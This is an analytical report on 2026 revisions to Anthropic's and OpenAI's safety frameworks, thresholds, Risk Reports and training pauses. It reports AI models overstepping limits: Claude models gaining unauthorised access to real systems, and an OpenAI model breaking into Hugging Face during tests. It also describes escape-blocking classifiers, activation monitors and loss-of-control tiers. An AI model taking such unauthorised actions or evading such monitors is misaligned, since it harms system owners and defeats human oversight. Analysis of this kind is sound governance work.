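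The evidence for the last premise is weaker than it looks. Anthropic quotes a RAND report that says its SL5 standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The quotation shows that a commitment to SL5 would have been unrealistic, but Anthropic now recommends SL4 for both of its highest thresholds. Karnofsky's judgement that state-proof security could not be achieved within two years fits the old requirement better, though he published no estimate of the cost.

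Even if all five premises hold, they support only an exception for when rivals are careless, which the old policy already had. Anthropic needed a further reason to turn that exception into its general policy.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky gave that reason based on his experience working under the old policy. He had pushed for the change for about a year and saw it mainly as a way to fix a design flaw.

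In his view, commitments work when they set an ambitious but achievable target, as the ASL-3 rules on misuse did. Those rules made many teams cooperate on filters against jailbreaks, and he doubted that the company would have reached the same robustness without them. The ASL-4 goals, however, were so distant that staff could either pursue approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security a little at a time and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

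He also thought the rules put pressure on the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have halted the business, so Anthropic had an enormous incentive to find that it had not. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he had felt the pressure. He expected Risk Reports to be more candid without an automatic penalty for bad news.

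The best argument for the revision is that any rule with consequences gives people a reason to avoid triggering it. But removing the consequences is only one remedy, and another is to let someone else decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic removed the consequences and postponed compulsory outside review to a point that its models had not reached.

Karnofsky rejected keeping the old text and invoking the footnote when necessary, because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one based on what would make risk low and one based on what they could achieve. He also feared that using an exception at the last moment would teach other companies to abandon their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He thought embarrassment, unhappy managers and poor performance reviews would still be a strong incentive to meet Roadmap goals, though he admitted that the threat of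 halting training had been a stronger one.

### GovAI's assessment and other criticisms

GovAI reacted negatively at first but became more positive on closer reading. It saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. It preferred the last, since the exception would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding.

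It still thought that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise attracts scrutiny that a candid Risk Report does not. GovAI itself replied that it had never expected Anthropic to pause, and that the footnote had always offered a way out. Calvin made the criticism more bluntly in autumn 2026, listing the end of "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" among the ways Anthropic had fallen short of its image. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered his list at length and, according to Mowshowitz, defended this change as necessary for flexibility. That is a reason for some flexibility, but it does not explain why none of the old obligation to stop should remain when rivals' behaviour is unknown.

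A second worry was trust, because many people had understood the pause as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for this impression. He wanted readers to judge a revision on its merits without treating every loosening as a betrayal. GovAI largely agreed with Anthropic's reasons, but thought trust would depend on what the company did next.

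GovAI also feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Karnofsky thought little would be lost, since he did not believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. If he was right, the promises would have done little to slow companies down, but they might still have been useful to a regulator looking for a standard that companies had already accepted.

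The most practical complaint was that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. GovAI suggested a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Karnofsky objected that rigid commitments can force a company into serious mistakes, but this does not apply to GovAI's proposals. A board vote takes little effort, and it would have put someone other than the two executives in charge of the decision.

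Finally, GovAI argued that a company that blames its position on a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei later did so, calling in June for governments to have the power to block model releases. By the end of November he also wanted them to be able to block training.

### The training pauses of 2026

Six months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused some training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains the company's response to two sets of incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times because of a mistake in an outside company's test environment. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test. In both cases, Anthropic had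 switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks for the tests.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some still awaited manual review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic told Axios that it had used the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). A new classifier blocks a model's escape attempts and alerts a human (CNA, *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*). About 150 product engineers moved to security and related work. OpenAI had announced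 a two-week pause shortly before, so Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose one (Nolan, 2026).

Neither version of the policy called for the August pauses. Version 2.2 tied pauses to thresholds and had no rule for a model that broke out of a test. The August pauses are therefore poor evidence on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise, but they are relevant to two of the deletions. Anthropic paused because of cyberattack ability, a danger it had removed from the policy in February. In version 2.2 it had also promised to rehearse procedures that included a training pause. The company may have kept both its tests and its procedures without promising to.

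Amodei announced the second, larger interruption on 30 November. Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. It was mainly meant to protect the weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects and that Anthropic had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing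 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The delay weakens the strongest version of the collective-action argument. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for its rivals. A company that can delay on its own could also commit to doing so in advance, at least up to a stated length, which is close to what GovAI had asked for in the spring.

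The delay is much weaker evidence that the dropped promise was unnecessary, because it shows what the present management chose under present conditions. A commitment is supposed to govern the case in which management would rather carry on. Amodei set no test that the company has to pass in January, so nobody outside can say whether it ended the delay too soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observed that outsiders had seen neither the original November date nor any way to check the new one. The same sceptical post noted that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, already mentioned the delay. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the post accepted that the company had postponed something.

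Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei expected to notice in time. The promise is weaker than the text Anthropic deleted in February because it appears in an essay and gives no threshold or procedure.

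That autumn, METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the gain to help from AI. Version 2.2 had set the AI R&D-5 threshold at twice the average pace of 2018 to 2024. The baselines and measures differ, so METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic's models had reached the old threshold. But under version 2.2, the company would have had to demonstrate that they had not. If it could not, it would have needed security against state-level theft before it resumed training, however long that took.

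## Anthropic's versions 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in 97 days. All four revisions are short, and the company described the first as mostly clarification. Two of them reword the automated R&D threshold. The policy's firmest remaining duties, compulsory outside review and the promises about competitors in Appendix A, depend on that threshold.

A model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI brings about a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Only the wording on acceleration has changed since April.

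### Version 3.1: what has to double

Version 3.0 described the acceleration as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either model progress or researcher productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, specified that it meant model progress.

In the policy's example of doubling the rate of progress, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

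Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by less than a factor of two. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress but computation grew as usual, the year would bring 3 × 9, or 27-fold growth, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. Even that is optimistic, because researchers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic therefore chose the reading that is harder to meet, which is a doubling of overall progress. The 81-fold figure for that doubling is only an illustration. Anthropic's 2024 estimate of normal growth, including better prompting and tools, was about 35-fold a year, and doubling that rate gives roughly 1,200-fold.

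Version 3.1 also changed the baseline from the years 2018 to 2024 to the rate of progress Anthropic would "expect in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". This is arguably a better comparison, because progress in 2026 could be faster than in 2020 simply because companies spend more. But only Anthropic has the data to estimate this rate, whereas anyone could try to measure progress over a past period.

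The new baseline raises a flag on the threshold question because it is less definite, and on the timing question because Anthropic's models were already nearing the old thresholds in February. Anthropic's accounts of the change differ slightly. On its policy page, Anthropic denied that the update significantly changed the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

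In the other notable edit in version 3.1, Anthropic added to Appendix A that it may pause in situations the appendix does not cover, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It said this was already true under version 3.0. The answer to all seven questions is "no", because the edit neither removes nor adds a duty.

### Version 3.4: the fastest past rate

The changelog records no further edits to the acceleration wording until 8 July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect and raised the threshold in two places.

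Progress must now be double the expected rate without AI and also double "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. A footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations. Suppose the expected rate is ninefold a year, but the industry once kept up a 15-fold rate for three generations. The old bar would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold a year, and the new one would be 15 × 15, or 225-fold, which is almost two and a half years of expected progress in one year.

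The second edit replaces "could" with "seems likely to". Under version 3.1, it was enough that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration if it continued. The edited text requires that this outcome seem likely.

The table applies both versions to four imaginary years. All figures are yearly growth in effective compute, and "met" refers only to the doubling.

| Expected without AI | Fastest past rate without AI | Actual growth | Versions 3.1 to 3.3 | Version 3.4 |
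|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Met | Met |
| 9-fold | 15-fold | 150-fold | Met | Not met |
| 9-fold | 15-fold | 225-fold | Met | Met |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold | Met | Not met |

The last row is the case that prompted the edit. There, chips and money have run short, so progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, yet no faster than before. Anthropic said in the changelog that it would not count this as crossing the threshold. The threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up the building of better AI. If other factors keep slowing progress, the trend may simply continue.

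That is a fair account of runaway acceleration, but the threshold also triggers precautions against other dangers. In the same row of the policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems at this point might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to tamper with the evidence. A company that owes half its progress to AI has that problem even if its overall pace is not rising. The separate threshold for misaligned AI still covers such a company but does not require outside review.

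The threshold and timing questions flag the change, but it remains unjudged because Anthropic presented it as settling an open question about what the threshold meant, and no analyst seems to have assessed the new wording itself.

### Version 3.2: more power for the Trust

Version 3.2, of 29 April, concerns the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. It made three changes:

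- The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report or part of one, and Anthropic must then arrange it. The review may be public or private.
- Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Until then it only had to consult the Trust and the board.
- Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses.

The authority question flags the first two changes, because the Trust now shares a decision that used to belong to Anthropic's management. It does not flag the briefings, since the Trust gains information and nobody loses any. The briefings partly make up for the quarterly report that the Trust lost in version 2.0.

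Both flags fall on changes that strengthen oversight, because the authority question applies whichever way power moves. This creates little extra work here, as Anthropic could justify the change in a sentence. The question could instead ask whether power has moved to someone *less* independent, but a scorer would then have to rank the independence of the board, the Trust and the executives, which is open to dispute.

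The August 2026 report was the Trust's first opportunity to use its new power to request a review, and it did not do so. Mowshowitz noted this in *Anthropic Risk Report* and wrote that in the Trust's place he would request one next time at the latest. Since he wanted the Trust to use the power, the flag on that power counts as a false alarm. The flag on approving reviewers is unjudged.

Outsiders reviewed parts of that report anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review, but it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. The Trust's power to request a review could matter because such a review must follow the policy's formal procedure, which requires reviewers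 to protect confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like.

### Version 3.3: novel weapons and single models

On 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.1, a model met it if it could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and use weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the model must be able to substitute for the expertise whose scarcity currently prevents such weapons from being developed.

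Several footnotes make the new test more concrete. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top programmes. The model must enable it to do everything from designing an agent to spreading it, when with only, for example, the best AI models of 2023, it would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

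Two models show that the threshold moved in both directions.

| What the model can do | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly speeds up an expert team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist | Met | Not met |
| Replaces the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not met | Met |

The record of improvements includes the lower bar for harm and the clearer definitions. The threshold question still gets a "yes", because significant help is no longer enough to meet the threshold. The timing question gets a "yes" for the same reason as before. Anthropic wanted the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern", and the new wording identifies what stops most would-be attackers. But a capable state programme already employs such specialists, and a model that only made them faster could also be dangerous.

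Version 3.3 also changed the rules for updates between Risk Reports. Previously, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of what had changed if it released a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Now it compares the new model with every model whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly, including in the system cards that accompany releases.

This lets capabilities rise in small steps without a discussion. Suppose that "significantly" means a gain of 20 points on some scale, that the latest Risk Report covers a model at 100, and that Anthropic then releases a model at 115 and analyses it in a system card. The next model scores 130. The old rule would require a discussion because this model is 30 points above the one in the Risk Report, but the new rule would not, because it is only 15 points above the last model analysed. Outsiders would still have the analysis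 of the model at 115, and the next Risk Report must cover both models. The detection question flags the change.

Anthropic narrowed the duty for internal models as well. It previously had to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant new risks under any of the policy's thresholds. Now it must do so only for risks from misalignment and automated research. By version 3.4, the same limit applied to the internal models that a Risk Report must cover. The public can hardly misuse a model it cannot reach, which may be why Anthropic left out weapons. Someone could still steal the model, though, so the detection question flags this change too.

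### The other changes in version 3.4

Besides the threshold, version 3.4 changed who reads Risk Reports, which models they cover and how outsiders review them.

Anthropic used to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. Wider access does make leaks more likely, but Anthropic also relies on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and there will be fewer of them. The authority question flags the change because many staff lose the right to read the full report.

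A Risk Report now covers every model available to the public on a date up to 30 days before publication, rather than on the day of publication. Anthropic argued that this would let it write a more thorough report without last-minute additions. Because the next report can come six months after the last, a model released just after the coverage date might wait about seven months for full treatment. This delay raises a concern under the detection question.

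The August report was the first under the new rule, and Anthropic seems to have used the full 30 days allowed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the publication date as 14 August, and METR's review of the report covers models as of 15 July.

Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version of a report and aims to give a brief reason for it. This is an improvement, though the company said its previous report had already met the standard.

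**Divided reviews.** Different outside reviewers may now read different sections, as long as each section has at least one reviewer. Few people are expert in both virology and AI research, so this should make good reviewers easier to find. But no outsider has to see the whole report, and judging overall risk requires understanding how the sections fit together. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the older text referred to sharing "the Risk Report" with reviewers, so the change counts as a narrower protection under the safeguard question.

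The answer to the timing question is "yes" for the changes to readers and coverage dates. Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February and had to publish another within six months, so in early July it would soon have had to meet both rules. In its changelog, Anthropic describes both changes as loosening requirements and defends them, so they go on the reference list as disputed.

### The threshold in use

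Anthropic was already close to its new threshold when version 3.4 took effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's August Risk Report put the speedup from AI below twofold. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below twofold and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

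METR, which had access to the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Any acceleration that meets version 3.4's wording would also meet version 3.1's, so if the July models met the new wording, they also met the old one, but they could have met the old one without meeting the new.

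The condition about the fastest past rate could matter a great deal. Zinner also reported that Anthropic was fairly confident the 2025 speedup had causes other than AI. If so, the 2025 rate can serve as the past rate that has to be doubled, provided it lasted three model generations. Version 3.1 had no such condition, although Anthropic might have reached a similar baseline through its estimate of the expected rate.

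METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered newer models, including unreleased ones. Scores on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In the policy's example, where normal growth is ninefold a year and the bar is 81-fold, 1.9 times the normal rate would mean 65-fold growth a year, with an interval from 27-fold to 470-fold. A benchmark index does not measure effective compute, so these figures only illustrate how wide the uncertainty is.

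Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. Because 12 is so much larger than 1.9, Anthropic's choice in version 3.1 about what the threshold meant had a large effect. If the threshold had meant doubled productivity and these estimates are even roughly right, Anthropic would have crossed it well before November.

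Anthropic applies the threshold to one model at a time in its system cards. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on the policy and METR's report, that the threshold "has already been crossed". In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

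### What Anthropic activated in November

The day after that card was published, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Its 2 November filing had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner, the new determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models.

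Eight days later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy on the eve of its stock market debut. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary based on the headline and opening lines of that report, links the activation to the changed filing. The part in question is therefore the automated R&D threshold, specifically its test for dramatic acceleration, as worded in version 3.4. On 12 November, Zinner found no newer entry about the policy on Anthropic's page.

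The decision rested on the word "expect", which predates version 3.4. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both count a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". Zinner defended the use of expectations, arguing that benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will decide too late. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details would help others go faster, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

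The policy requires less than the word "activated" suggests. Meeting the threshold requires the security projects, activity logs and alignment tests in Anthropic's own plans. Many of these were already under way, and none involves a pause. Outside review becomes compulsory only when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic maintained that its newest released model had not. The promises in Appendix A take effect earlier, because they also cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but they require a delay only if Anthropic has firm evidence about its rivals' progress or precautions. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". When Amodei announced a training delay on 30 November, Anthropic was therefore using the freedom it had spelled out in version 3.1.

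### Scores

The table leaves out improvements that raised no flag.

| Change | "Yes" | "Cannot tell" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1: Acceleration measured against an estimate, not 2018–2024 | Threshold, timing | | Unjudged |
| 3.1: Freedom to pause stated | | | No flag |
| 3.2: Trust can request outside reviews | Authority | | False alarm |
| 3.2: Trust must approve reviewers | Authority | | Unjudged |
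| 3.3: Novel-weapons threshold requires replacing specialists | Threshold, timing | | Unjudged |
| 3.3: New releases compared with all models already analysed | Detection | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.3: Weapons risk of internal models needs no separate analysis | Detection | Timing | Unjudged |
| 3.4: Acceleration must double the fastest past rate and seem likely to grow | Threshold, timing | | Unjudged |
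| 3.4: Full Risk Report for at least 200 staff, not all with clearance | Authority, timing | | Listed by Anthropic, disputed |
| 3.4: Risk Report covers models as of up to 30 days earlier | Detection, timing | | Listed by Anthropic, disputed |
| 3.4: Each outside reviewer may see only part of the report | Safeguard | Timing | Unjudged |

The questions flagged ten changes, including both listed weakenings and one false alarm. The other seven, including all three flagged on thresholds, have no published verdict. The bindingness and coverage questions flagged nothing.

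## Rules changed outside the main framework, 2026

The seven questions are useful only when a company edits the main framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic also changed their rules elsewhere. Each wrote a separate document for regulators. Anthropic also changed safety goals that have their own web page, and OpenAI set new training rules in a series of blog posts.

### Frameworks written for regulators

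California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), lists four main duties for the developers the law covers. They must publish a framework, post a report before offering a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents.

For the first duty, both companies wrote a new document instead of relying on their existing framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a document that serves both SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness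 Framework "the foundation" of its approach, so both documents apply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than its Preparedness Framework. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The practical difference is smaller, because OpenAI describes the dangerous abilities in almost the same way in both documents.

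| Danger | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical levels | Tiers 2 and 3, in almost the same words |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | Tiers 2 and 3, in almost the same words |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research topic | Listed, with no tier of their own |
| Evading control, gathering resources | Research topics | Tiers for loss of control, mostly exploratory |
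| Manipulation | Not tracked | Listed, with no tiers defined |

The loss-of-control tiers are the largest addition. A model at Tier 2 can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A model at Tier 3 might gather resources while people try to stop it, which is close to the self-replication danger that OpenAI made a research topic in 2025. Each tier also requires great general skill, so a model that deceived its overseers well but did most other work badly would not clearly fit either.

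OpenAI has added a category for harmful manipulation, a year after it stopped tracking persuasion. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, and it estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three categories. It believes that monitoring after release may suit this danger better than testing before release, and it has not restored its old requirement to test for it before release.

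Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, with capability tiers for each. Two months after publishing it, Anthropic dropped cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons in version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. Those removals remain flagged, but Anthropic could have explained in a sentence that the compliance framework already covered all three. The strength of that explanation depends on which safeguards each tier triggers.

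Anthropic did not include automated AI research among the dangers listed in its compliance framework, although it is the most consequential threshold in the company's voluntary policy.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. Under the EU Code, every update should come with a changelog that gives the reasons, a version number and the date. Both call for a review at least once a year.

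OpenAI wrote these duties into a section on "framework change management". The Safety Advisory Group, the executive leadership or any of five named officers may propose an update. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI then presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and publishes the changes and their justifications within 30 days of the update. The section names no one who must approve a change, and it does not define "material".

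Of the rules in force, this is the closest to the review that the screening questions are meant to trigger, but it is weaker than the nuclear rule, which requires an operator to get approval before making a change. OpenAI may explain a change up to a month after making it, so a weaker rule could already have governed a release before anyone outside the company read the reason. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on timing because it requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect.

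The legal duty to explain changes also covers only the compliance framework. In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 because it meant that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but under its own division between a compliance framework and a voluntary policy, the law would not have required it to do so. The same applies to a change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

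The two OpenAI texts are not fully separate, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release. If OpenAI rewrote that appendix, it would change the rules behind its legal document without editing that document. Also, in Europe the public text is only a summary of what OpenAI calls its Safety & Security Framework.

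The answers to all seven questions would have been "no" for these two documents when they appeared, because neither company removed anything from its main framework to write them. Nobody would have asked the questions, since a new document has no earlier version to compare it with. They would matter if a rule later moved between a company's main framework and its new document. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework, while lawyers oversee changes to its legal framework, so moving a threshold from one to the other would get a "yes" on the authority question.

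### Goals that changed on the Roadmap

Anthropic keeps the goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, guessed that this is because the company updates them so often. But GovAI explained that Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals once it reaches the automated R&D threshold, so changing a goal can change what the policy requires.

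Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to the Roadmap, with twelve entries between 2 April and 19 October. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified", with their old wording. Most of the log entries record goals that Anthropic met or added. The best result was an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic compared it with outsiders looking for the same weaknesses, on eight questions and three generations of filter. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic met this goal almost three months early.

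Three entries changed a goal that Anthropic had not finished.

On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of a security project from 15 May to 30 September. The project was a small prototype of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and tight physical controls. The first phase was an inventory of the necessary components, with a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. Anthropic wanted to use the resources for a wider programme of security improvements, and it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two.

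The reason is plausible. But Anthropic says it will strive not to make goals less ambitious on the grounds that it "simply can't execute", and it is hard for outsiders to distinguish that from having too few people for two projects at once. The answer to the timing question is "yes", because the deadline was ten days away, and the answer to the other six is "no".

In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, though it had not focused on physical security controls, which were part of the original description. The screening questions could not flag this because the goal's wording had not changed. A company can lower a goal by judging generously whether it has met it. On the same day, Anthropic added a goal on the physical security of its data centres.

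Anthropic's public Constitution sets out the principles it wants its Claude models to follow. Anthropic had aimed to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". On 10 July, it changed this to within 90 days of deploying, inside or outside the company, a model trained on the new text, and called the edit a clarification. If staff revised the Constitution on 1 March and deployed a model trained on the revision on 1 June, the target date for publication would be 30 May under the old wording and 30 August under the new.

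This edit changes when the public learns something. It does not change a test, a threshold or a safeguard, or give anyone else the power to decide, so none of the questions flags it. The answer to the timing question is "cannot tell", because outsiders do not know whether an unpublished revision was waiting.

On 19 October, 18 days after its target date, Anthropic retired the whole goal on upholding the Constitution. It had kept the public text current and reported its tests of Claude's behaviour, but it had challenged its arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the Constitution. That check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a recent repeat found nothing either.

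Stopping a check that never finds anything is reasonable, although this kind of check is partly a safeguard in case the other reviews fail later. The detection question gets a "yes" because the check became rarer. The timing question also gets a "yes." Anthropic still promises to publish updates to the Constitution within 90 days, but the alignment part of the Roadmap no longer has any dated goals. Three weeks later, the company announced that it had met the automated R&D threshold, at which those goals were supposed to apply. The same Roadmap page still listed "systematic alignment audits" among the things Anthropic expected to have in place by then.

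Two other entries nearly count as modifications. Anthropic wrote a promised internal report on how long to keep customers' data, then decided not to set a new goal on the subject. The original wording allowed this, and Anthropic said a major project was already under way. On 29 July, it corrected a deadline from 15 to 30 September. The archived text of 5 May already gave 30 September, so the correction was not another postponement.

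Someone who applied the questions only to the policy would have missed all of this. On the policy's web page, Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had achieved two Roadmap goals, but by 1 July it had not mentioned the May postponement there. The Roadmap's own log did include the postponement and the reason for it.

### OpenAI's rules by announcement

In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

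The next change concerned a different model, Astra. OpenAI paused some of its Astra work on 7 August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework's wording applies to a model that *reaches* that level, so the pause was more cautious than the text required. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

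Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extended monitoring to other models. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. The Preparedness Framework makes safeguards during development a general requirement only at Critical, so the new rule starts one level lower.

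OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the likely violation is serious, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent might therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects a concern. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors, which is much less than 20% of all OpenAI's computing.

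By autumn the rules covered whole stages of a model's development and use. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers "should" have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and called full safety cases an aspiration. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access.

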